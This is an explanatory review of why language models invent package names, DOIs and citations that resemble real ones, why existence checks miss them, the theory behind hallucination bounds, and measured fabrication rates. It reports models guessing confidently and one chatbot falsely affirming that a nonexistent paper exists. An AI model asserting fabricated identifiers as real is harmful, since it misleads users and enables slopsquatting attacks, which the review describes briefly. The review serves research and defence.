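# Fabricated identifiers that resemble real names, and why existence checks miss them

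## Identifiers, registries and existence checks

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes produce names for software packages, papers and court decisions that do not exist. The names usually follow the same pattern as real ones. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examined a reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378. Schleider does publish on single-session interventions for teenagers and has written with both co-authors. The journal is real, the volume number is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI (digital object identifier, the code that publishers and preprint repositories assign to a document) begins like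 the journal's real DOIs but does not lead to a document.

An identifier, such as a package name, a DOI, a case citation or a web address, is a string meant to pick out exactly one thing. Berners-Lee, in a draft of the standard for web addresses, says that an identifier distinguishes a thing from all others "within its scope of identification". The same short string can therefore name a Python package, a different JavaScript package, or nothing, depending on where one looks. A registry is the list or database that records which identifiers of one kind exist. PyPI is the registry for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages, and Crossref for the DOIs of many journals.

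A fabricated identifier is one that an AI system produced and that named nothing of the intended kind at the time. The usual term in the literature is "hallucinated". The qualifiers "of the intended kind" and "at the time" are needed because a DOI can lead to a paper on a different subject from the one cited, and a package name that meant nothing in April may belong to a real package by November.

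### Names that lie between real ones

Many fabricated identifiers fall between real names, which can happen in two ways. One is recombination, in which each part is real, or nearly so, and only the combination is new. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the education researcher Ben Williamson describes a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication" as a 2021 article by Williamson in the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson has published in that journal and writes about all three topics in the title, but never wrote the article. A web search then turned up the same title with a 2022 date, a different journal and a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, who has written with Williamson.

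In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In 27 of them, the main flaw was a blend of real and invented details. Ansari classified another 66 as overlapping with no real work, but that class seems too broad, because several of its examples combine invented details with the name of a real venue, such as *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. The 27% is therefore better read as a lower bound for such blends.

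The other way is to fill a gap in a series. Versions, model sizes, journal volumes and page numbers run in sequences that have gaps. If a developer has released versions 2, 3 and 5 of a program, "version 4" looks as plausible as the real versions, and an invented member of Alibaba's Qwen family of language models fills the same kind of gap. One reference can combine both mechanisms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, reports a citation that has a real title and the correct conference, but lists prominent scholars who did not write the paper and gives a starting page, 974, on which no paper in that volume begins.

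The form of a fabricated name is little help in detecting it. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references for neurocritical care, found that many fabricated references were complete in every field and could not be told from real ones without checking several databases.

The form of a fabricated reference also doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the error. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) examines a nonexistent paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay does not fully trust those dates because the papers come from very poor sources. People also garble references when they merge two papers or copy a bibliography without reading it. Researchers can therefore only infer that AI produced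 a nonexistent reference they find in print, whereas in an experiment they can observe this directly in the model's output.

### Five checks and three questions

An existence check is any test of whether an identifier is real. Five kinds are in common use, and a pass means something different in each:

- An exact lookup asks whether this string is on the registry's list.
- A similarity match asks whether anything on the list is close enough to the string.
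- A web search asks whether any page mentions it.
- A call to a server asks whether something answers at that address.
- Asking a model yields a judgement, which may or may not rest on one of the other four.

Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, observes that developers rarely verify a software package's name beyond seeing whether the install succeeds. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector for fabricated package names that also starts by checking whether the package exists. PyPI's server returns code 200 for a package that exists and 404 for one that does not. It also returns 200 for a package that an attacker has just registered, so the detector then examines the package's metadata, such as whether it has maintainers and a link to a code repository.

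Web search has a different weakness, because it can establish only that a page mentions a paper. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper with 43 citations. The chatbot answered confidently that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal, which only cited it.

Similarity matching needs a measure of closeness, such as edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Paper" and "papers" are one edit apart. The measure is less useful in a crowded registry. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) studied 104 package names that five AI models all invented and found that 54 were one edit from a registered package and 81 were within two.

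Normalisation means rewriting names to a common form before comparing them, so that trivial differences in case, punctuation or abbreviation are ignored. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* prescribes normalising names before any lookup by converting capitals to lowercase and replacing each run of dots, hyphens and underscores with a single hyphen.

The five checks involve three separate questions: whether the string resolves, meaning that a registry or server returns something for it; whether it resolves to the intended thing; and whether it was real when the model wrote it. People often answer the first question and assume they have answered the other two.

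A fabricated citation can carry a valid DOI that belongs to an unrelated article. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders, then searched for every reference by hand. Of 176 citations, 35 were fabricated, and 33 of those came with a DOI. Twelve of these DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to unrelated articles. Someone who only checked that the links worked would have accepted nearly two-thirds of the 33. The numbers are small and come from one model in June 2025, but the same problem also appears in published work. Ansari found four citations whose main flaw was a working identifier for a different paper, and another 29 with this as a secondary flaw. In the editorial covered by Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor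 editorial with fake references*, many links led to a "couldn't find this article" page, while others opened articles by different authors.

A failed lookup also doesn't prove that an identifier names nothing real. Berners-Lee points out in his draft that an identifier may name something no computer can fetch, such as a bound book in a library. Nesbitt notes that a software package name missing from the public registry may belong to a real package on a company's private one.

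The timing of an existence check is easy to overlook. Churilov collected code from the five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November, comparing each package's creation date with the time the model produced the name. Earlier versions of the study had used package lists from 2025. Of the names marked as fabricated using those lists, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model wrote them, so the models had been right and the lists were outdated. Another 25 names had no package in April but were registered later. A November lookup finds the names in both groups registered, even though the models had fabricated the 25.

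Researchers differ on when a package must have existed to count as real. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) count a package as hallucinated if it is missing from the registry or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. If no cutoff date is available, they use the date 90 days before the model's release. Suppose a developer publishes a package after the cutoff, and a month later the model names it. Krishna and colleagues would count the name as a hallucination, because the model could not have learned it in training, while Churilov would count it as real. The cutoff rule catches lucky guesses, including names that an attacker registered before the model was asked, but it works badly for a model that searches the web as it writes, because the model can find new packages that way. The definition of a fabricated identifier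 given above follows Churilov.

### How a check goes wrong

| | Identifier is real | Identifier is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes it | Correct | False acceptance |
| Check reports it as fabricated | False rejection | Correct |

Any tool that only follows links would wrongly accept the 21 working DOIs in the study by Linardon and colleagues. Such errors are hard to count in practice because nobody looks further at a name that passes. Ansari's sample of 100 citations, for instance, came entirely from a list that the detection company GPTZero compiled by flagging suspicious references with its tool and then reviewing them by hand, so it excludes any fabricated references that the tool passed.

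False rejections are more visible, and can outnumber the fabrications that a check correctly identifies. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in AI survey papers that had failed automatic verification. Only 5.1% were entirely invented, while 78.5% were real papers whose citation text had been corrupted when software extracted it from a PDF. Naddaf and Quill describe a better result for a commercial tool, which ranked some 4,000 publications by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found at least one invalid reference in 65. The references in 22 others were genuine, and the remaining 13 publications were unclear.

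In Python, existence checks can reject correct code because a package's install name may differ from its import name. Programmers install the image library Pillow as `Pillow` but import it as `PIL`, so a checker that looks up import names as package names will reject the code. *Names Can Hurt* attributes most of its detector's mistakes to such pairs. Churilov had to withdraw 26 names from an earlier list of supposedly invented names for the same reason.

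A more lenient check rejects fewer real names but accepts more fabricated ones. Tay warns that a citation index with loose matching may attach a nonexistent reference to a real paper with a similar title, which inflates that paper's citation count and creates a misleading citation trail. Churilov instead adds a third verdict, "unknown", for timeouts, server errors and disagreements between two lookup methods, so that a temporary fault cannot cause a real package to be labelled fabricated. A name counts as absent only if both methods return 404 in two rounds at least twelve hours apart.

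### Who can add a name

The harm a fabricated name can do depends on whether someone else can register it. Anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm. According to Churilov, uploads are free and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. An attacker can therefore claim a name that AI systems tend to invent and wait for people to install it. This is called slopsquatting, a term that came out of a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson in April 2025. Once the attacker registers the name, it passes an exact lookup and leads to working, hostile code.

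An outsider can't simply add a judgment to a court reporter (a published series of decisions), so an invented case won't later become a real entry the way an invented name can on an open registry. The harm comes through people who believe the case is real. A lawyer may rely on it, an opponent may spend hours looking for it, and a judge might be misled. A case's absence from the reporter also remains useful evidence for as long as the reporter is complete, whereas a name missing from an open registry this morning may be there tonight.

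| Identifier | Registry | Who can add a name |
|---|---|---|
| Package | PyPI, npm and similar registries | Almost anyone, if the name is free |
| Agent skill (a set of instructions that an AI agent loads for a task) | No single one; public skill directories and code-hosting sites | On open directories, usually anyone with an account |
| Model | Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face; a company's own list for models it serves | Anyone with an account, under their own account name; only the company on its own list |
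| Paper | Crossref and other DOI registries; preprint repositories | Publishers and repositories |
| Legal case | Court dockets and reporters | Courts, and the publishers who print their decisions |
| API endpoint (an address at which a service accepts requests from programs) | The provider's documentation and its server | The provider |
| Web address | The domain name system for the domain; the site's own server for each page | Anyone for a free domain; the site's owner for a page |

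Few registries are wholly open or closed. npm lets an organisation own a "scope", a prefix under which nobody else can register packages. Churilov sent the security company Socket 18 npm names that all five models had produced. Socket judged six of them unusable for an attack, four because they were in a scope owned by the Ember project. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names.

An outsider cannot add a nonexistent paper to a journal's archive, but the paper can still appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries for some references that it cannot match to any document. Tay suspects that it does this only after several papers cite the same work. These citation-only entries have a legitimate use, since a real book may exist only in print. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other scholarly indexes, appear not to create them.

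### Natural and induced fabrication

Krishna and colleagues also distinguish fabrications by where the name came from. In natural fabrication, a user asks for code that does some task, and the model's answer imports a package that does not exist. In induced fabrication, the prompt already contains the false name, and the model writes code that uses it. The natural rate measures how often ordinary requests produce a fabricated identifier, while the induced rate measures how often a model goes along with a false premise, whether that premise came from a user's faulty memory, an old tutorial or a deliberate trick.

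In their tests, induced fabrication occurred at nearly double the natural rate, but they made far fewer attempts to induce it and caution against relying on the comparison. They also use the result to advise developers to name the packages they want, since models readily use whatever package a prompt names. That helps only if the developer's own list is sound. If a user takes a name that one model generated unprompted and pastes it into a request to another, it becomes part of the second model's prompt.

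## Why models produce names that fit real patterns

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A package name usually takes several steps, so the model never handles it as a single object. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a model prefers real packages to invented ones. Because the model scores only tokens, the researchers first had to translate the package names into tokens.

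Suppose a user asks for a Python library and the model has written `scikit-` so far. In its training text, `learn` and `image` often come next, and both complete the name of a real package. Many other technical words would also fit, and some of them complete a name that nobody has registered. The model chooses the next word the same way in either case, so if the words that complete unregistered names have a combined probability of 5%, about one answer in twenty will contain an invented name.

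The model generates names without consulting a registry. Training adjusted it to give more probability to the token that came next in the text, so whether a name existed affected training only through how often people had written it. A developer can add a lookup outside the model. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, proposes monitoring package names as the model generates them.

The names models produce reflect the patterns they have learned. Most packages for the programming language Go are hosted on GitHub or golang.org, and the code models tested in *Secure or Suspect* (2025) mostly gave addresses on those two sites. More than half of the GitHub addresses were invented, typically with the right host and a made-up repository. Models also use words from the prompt in names. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) found that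 52% to 57% of invented package names, depending on the model, closely matched the words of the question in meaning. Real package names often describe their task too, so this figure would be more informative alongside the same measurement for real names. According to *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), invented names often follow natural naming conventions and look credible to human reviewers.

Ignorance of the subject only partly explains fabricated names. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for Python packages that work with a European weather centre's tools. It listed the real packages `cffi` and `iris` alongside nonexistent ones. They conclude that the model has learned some valid packages but distinguishes them poorly from plausible alternatives. Experiments with planted names also suggest this, since some models deny that a thing exists when asked directly but describe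 it when a question assumes it exists.

A model that generates text token by token must finish the name somehow once it has written `scikit-`. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method is not itself to blame for fabrication. The argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of its training text, including one that produces whole answers at once.

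### The statistical lower bound

The argument began with Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It also concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain sees rain on about 30% of those days. For such facts, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99% over training sets,

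```
hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration
                     − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations|
                     − 7 / √n
```

Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. MF, the "monofact" estimate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. The third term compares the number of true facts with the number of similar false statements, and is tiny when the false statements vastly outnumber the facts.

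Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much the data have missed. If you remove one document at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact occurred once. The share of facts seen once therefore estimates the chance that the next document will contain something new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false.

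Kalai and Vempala left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. In their Arbitrary Facts model, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The training data contain no errors, though they may contain "I don't know". For any training algorithm, with probability at least 99% over the choice of correct answers and training examples,

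```
err ≥ sr − 2 / min_c |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ
```

The symbols mean the following:

- **err** is the model's error rate, counted per response, on prompts that arrive with the same frequencies as in training.
- **N** is the number of training examples, each a prompt with a response, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- **sr** is the singleton rate: the number of prompts that appear exactly once in training with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by N.
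- **c** is a prompt, **E_c** is the set of wrong answers to it, and **min_c |E_c|** is the size of the smallest such set across all prompts.
- **δ** is the miscalibration. Take all prompt-and-response pairs in which the model gives the response a probability above 1 / min_c |E_c|. δ is the absolute difference between the total probability of those pairs under the model and under the training distribution.

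Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the model to classify responses as valid or invalid. Half the responses in the test set are valid and half are random errors, and a response is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The proof shows that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when classifying. For prompts whose answers never appeared in training, any algorithm misclassifies half the cases on average. The model's error rate when generating is therefore at least about the share of prompts with unseen answers, which the singleton rate estimates.

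The theorem has a second half, which shows that the floor is nearly as high as it could be. Some calibrated model satisfies

```
err ≤ sr − sr / (max_c |E_c| + 1) + 13 / √N
```

also with probability at least 99%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes this model. It memorises every answer it has seen, including those seen only once. On other prompts it says "I don't know" as often as the training data would and otherwise guesses at random. All its errors therefore fall on prompts with unseen answers, and the facts seen once serve only to estimate how common those prompts are.

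### A worked example

Suppose every software project has a codename of eight random letters, so nothing about a project hints at its name. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible codenames and far fewer projects, so a wrong guess will almost never match a real codename. The training data contain N = 100,000,000 correct question-and-answer pairs about codenames. Famous projects appear thousands of times, while 20 million projects appear exactly once.

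The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 0.20. The second term is 2 divided by 209 billion, which is negligible. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000, or about 0.0146. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and

```
err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0000 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.185
```

At least 18.5% of its responses will therefore give a false codename, and the rate for the best calibrated model is at most about 20.1%. For a model with δ = 0.05, the minimum is 13.5%.

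The size of the training set matters because the third term shrinks slowly as the set grows. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, the floor for a calibrated model drops to 8.2%. With 10,000 examples, the correction exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound gives no useful minimum. The same happens if every project in the data appears at least twice, because the singleton rate is then zero.

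The example can't be used as a forecast for a real model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the earlier bound empirically and found that the weights on its terms varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The paper therefore relies only on the general relationship between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination.

### What the bound assumes and leaves open

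Real identifiers are only partly arbitrary, so a model can learn from thousands of examples what package names, DOIs and volume numbers look like, much as it learns to spell. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, expect models to make few errors on regularities like these and many on one-off details. Whether a particular well-formed name exists is closer to a one-off detail. That would explain why fabricated names have the right form, but the paper's theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem considers only plausible responses and so every error it covers is plausible by definition.

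Patterns can also lower the minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala assume that, after training, all unseen facts are equally likely to be true. They note that a model may hallucinate less where unseen facts are predictable, as when people eat the same lunch every day. A developer's version numbers are similarly predictable, so a guess at the next one will sometimes be right.

The theory explains fabricated references to papers less well. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Few papers are therefore singletons, so the bound doesn't imply that a model must invent references. Yet GPT-4o fabricated a fifth of the references in the literature reviews that Linardon and colleagues had it write. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to store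 many other kinds of information in the same parameters. The same reasoning probably applies to popular software packages, which also appear in many places, such as tutorials and dependency lists.

Calibration matters less than the title of the 2023 paper implies. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace it with a simpler property, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They keep two of the earlier paper's assumptions, that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that produces anything new will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent it.

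Fabrication is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ is large and the bound does not imply that the system must hallucinate. Developers also train base models further before release, which can reduce both hallucination and calibration. The 2026 paper states that aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

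Why, then, do released models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
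| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. The 2026 paper found the same conflict between accuracy and avoiding errors in four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong and correct answers for all four models.

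Search tools help, but Kalai and colleagues warn that the scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Package names should be easier than most cases because a PyPI lookup shows definitively whether a name is listed, though the model or the software around it still has to run the lookup.

### Names copied from training text

Some names that models seem to have invented were already in the training text. The account so far doesn't cover these names, because it describes models assembling new ones and the bound assumes training data without errors. For *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write Python programs for problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They checked every imported package against PyPI, then searched large text collections for the missing names from eight of the models.

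| Model | Text searched | Distinct missing names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma, its actual training data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

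These models are old, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the counts are small. Only OLMo's developers had published its training data. For the other models, Ravichander and colleagues searched public web collections instead, so the widely quoted 72% for Llama-3-70B describes text that may or may not have been in its training data. The figure from OLMo's actual training data is 38%.

They then read the matching documents for five names per model and found several ways in which a name could mislead:

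- **Local imports.** A programmer splits a project into files and imports one from another. The import line looks just like one for a public package, but the name means nothing outside that project.
- **A different name in the index.** The package exists, but PyPI lists it under another name.
- **Deprecated packages.** The name was once valid, and old code still uses it.
- **Classes and functions.** The name belongs to a component inside some other package.
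- **Other languages.** The name appears in a program that isn't written in Python.

In most of these cases, the training text was correct, and the name was wrong only where the model reused it. In the second case, the model may not have made an error, because the study looked up import names in a list of install names. The study therefore probably rejected some valid names as "hallucinated".

A model is wrong to give a package's import name as the name to install, and small models that run on a developer's own computer still made this mistake in 2026. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* flagged `pil` 36 times (the package to install is Pillow) and `skimage` once (the package is `scikit-image`). Both `pil` and `skimage` are registered on PyPI, so an exact lookup would not have caught either error.

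Better Llama models may invent fewer names while repeating misleading ones about as often. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B, the number of missing names not found in C4 fell from 30 to 8, while the number found there barely changed, from 23 to 21. This is only suggestive, because the counts are small and C4 is a stand-in for the models' training data. The pattern may also not hold for other identifiers. Ravichander and colleagues did not trace invented references, and when they looked at invented meetings between historical figures, they rarely found both names in the same document.

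### Telling composed names from copied ones

For a single name, the two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If the model composed the name | If the model copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the full training text | Absent, or present by coincidence | Present, in a context that explains the mistake |
| Change the task in the prompt | Parts of the name change with the task | The same name tends to come back |
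| Retrain without the documents that contain it | The name appears about as often | The name becomes rare |

If the first test finds a string nowhere in the complete training data, the model can't have copied it whole. A match is weaker evidence of copying, because short and generic names turn up somewhere in any large web collection. Several examples in the HALOGEN study are placeholders like "your module here", and one is an ordinary English word. A fair comparison would also search for made-up names of similar length and style that no model had produced, to see how many match by chance.

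Repetition is also weak evidence, because a name that keeps coming back may have a source in the training text or may simply be the most natural combination of familiar parts. The names that all five of Churilov's models invented fit either explanation, since the models have learned the same conventions and were probably trained on many of the same repositories. A name can also arise both ways, for instance when a model takes a module name from someone's private project and adds a common prefix. Retraining would be the most convincing test, but it is expensive and requires access to the training data. Ravichander and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

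Different existence checks are likely to fail for copied and composed names. If a name was copied from a local import or an old tutorial, a web search will find pages that use it in working code. A composed name may not appear online, but its parts come from real names, so a loose similarity check can match it to one of those names.

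## Experiments that ask models for software packages

Software packages are the easiest identifiers to study in bulk, because researchers can compare thousands of names with a registry's complete public list. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025). They gave 16 models a wide range of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, collected 576,000 code samples, and looked for the recommended packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct invented names.

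### The 2024 baseline

Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had Meta's Llama-2 turn the descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. Three of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI, and the other 13 were open models that anyone can download. The rates for six of the 16, counted per mention, were:

| Model | Type | Python | JavaScript |
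|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Commercial | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | Commercial | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Commercial | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| WizardCoder 33B | Open | 14.31% | 14.93% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Open | 13.63% | 27.45% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Open | 26.12% | 35.71% |

The widely quoted averages, 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, are simple means over all the tests, each of which covers one model in one language. The paper also gives 3.59% as GPT-4 Turbo's overall rate, but its full results show this is the rate for Python alone. With JavaScript included, the rate is 3.76%.

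Spracklen and colleagues did not read package names from the import lines in the code, since import names and package names can differ. They collected names in three other ways:

- They picked out the install commands that models volunteered, which appeared in about 7% of the output.
- They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed.
- They repeated the original task and asked which packages would be useful for it.

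Nearly all the package names came from the two follow-up questions. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, only 1,381 of 76,313 mentions came from install commands. Fifty-two of the mentions from install commands (3.8%) were of packages that don't exist, which is close to the model's rate for all mentions.

The follow-up questions may have encouraged guessing. Both required the answer to begin with a package name, except when the prompt contained no code. A model that had written a program using only Python's built-in features therefore had no correct answer to give. An earlier, preliminary test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates more than four times as high, 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the model is asked.

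Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because attackers may have registered some invented names before the researchers downloaded the lists in January 2024. Checks can also overcount fabrications. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out that modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and have no entry on PyPI, so a simple lookup counts them as fabricated. In their tests, this mistake raised the measured Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points, from 19.0% to 28.4%.

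They consider this a general flaw in earlier studies, but it may not have affected the 2024 baseline. Churilov initially checked names against the lists Spracklen and colleagues published, and found no built-in modules among the supposed fabrications. Since almost every Python program imports built-in modules, either the lists or an earlier processing step must have accounted for them.

### Repetition and resemblance

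To see whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account for a general audience, rounds the first figure to 45% and reports that about 60% of the names reappeared at least once.

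The 43% may overstate how often different users would see the same name. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at 0.01 a model almost always gives its most probable answer. If they used the same setting to measure the 43%, much of the repetition came from asking an identical question with almost no randomness. Chatbot users word their questions differently, and chatbots usually run at a higher temperature.

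An invented name is often the model's most likely answer, so randomness does not explain most of the fabrication. The OpenAI models' fabrication rates rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, then climbed steeply, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. Restricting models to their most likely tokens made the rates slightly worse on average.

The 16 models mostly fabricated different package names, even though they included several versions of the same models. Of these names, 81% each appeared in only one model's output.

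Most of the names were also some distance from any real one. For 76,489 distinct invented Python names, the researchers measured the edit distance to the nearest package on PyPI:

| Edits to the nearest real name | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Spracklen and colleagues conclude that most fabrications are not simple misspellings, which seems right. They also suggest that two names ten or more edits apart probably have no common theme, but this doesn't follow. If a model joins two real names of ten letters each, the result is ten edits from either one, even though both parts are real. Edit distance can't distinguish recombined names from names with no real parts, so the table doesn't show how many of the 76,489 were recombined.

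Of the fabricated Python package names, 6,705 (8.7%) matched JavaScript packages on npm, although npm is so large that some of those matches are probably coincidences. Only 133 (0.17%) belonged to packages that developers or PyPI had since deleted.

The researchers also tested whether models could serve as an existence check. They gave four models a set of names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. CodeLlama called most names valid, so it would have accepted a large share of fabricated ones.

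### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 responses. The paper's current version, its fourth, was published in November 2026 and replaces every number in the earlier versions.

| Model | Fabricated, per mention | Responses with at least one fabrication | Responses without usable code |
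|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per response. Its per-response rate is low mostly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. Among responses with code, its rate is about 3.1%, the third highest of the five models. Churilov ran this model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, which may also have affected the result.

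The per-mention differences among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the larger model in a family usually does better. Earlier versions of the paper partly attributed this result to Haiku's extended thinking, but Churilov withdrew that explanation after finding that the code had never turned the feature on.

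The gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level, since DeepSeek V3.2 is open and its rate falls within the range of the others. Small open models remain much worse. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in four programming languages. The share of package mentions that were fabricated, with built-in modules counted as real, ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

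Their results also depend heavily on the unit of counting. In Rust, 63.1% of the packages that the small Qwen model mentioned did not exist. The average fabricated share per prompt was lower, at 39.8%, because the longest lists contained the most fabricated packages.

The corrected figures from Churilov's study are rates of 3.63% to 5.02% and 104 names that all five models invented. The older figures, 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names, are still in circulation. They appear in the abstract of a talk that Churilov (2026) gave in October at an open-source security conference, and 張 (2026) repeated them three days later in *幽靈依賴*, an article on a Taiwanese news site. The security company Secure.com had already used the 127 in a July headline, *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026). All three appeared before the correction.

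張 also writes that 38% of invented names join two real ones, 13% resemble misspellings and 51% are pure inventions. The shares add up to 102% and the article gives no source for them, which limits their use as a measure of how many invented names resemble real ones.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Churilov concludes that the newer models perform about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is loose, although both studies used the same prompts and counted per mention. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, and did not ask the two follow-up questions that had produced nearly all the names in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had mentioned more than three packages per task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned fewer than one.

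Two patterns also reversed between the studies. In 2024, all 14 models tested in both languages had higher fabrication rates in JavaScript than in Python, but in 2026, all five had higher rates in Python. The Stack Overflow questions produced more fabrication than the AI-written tasks in 29 of the 30 tests in 2024, but less for every model in 2026.

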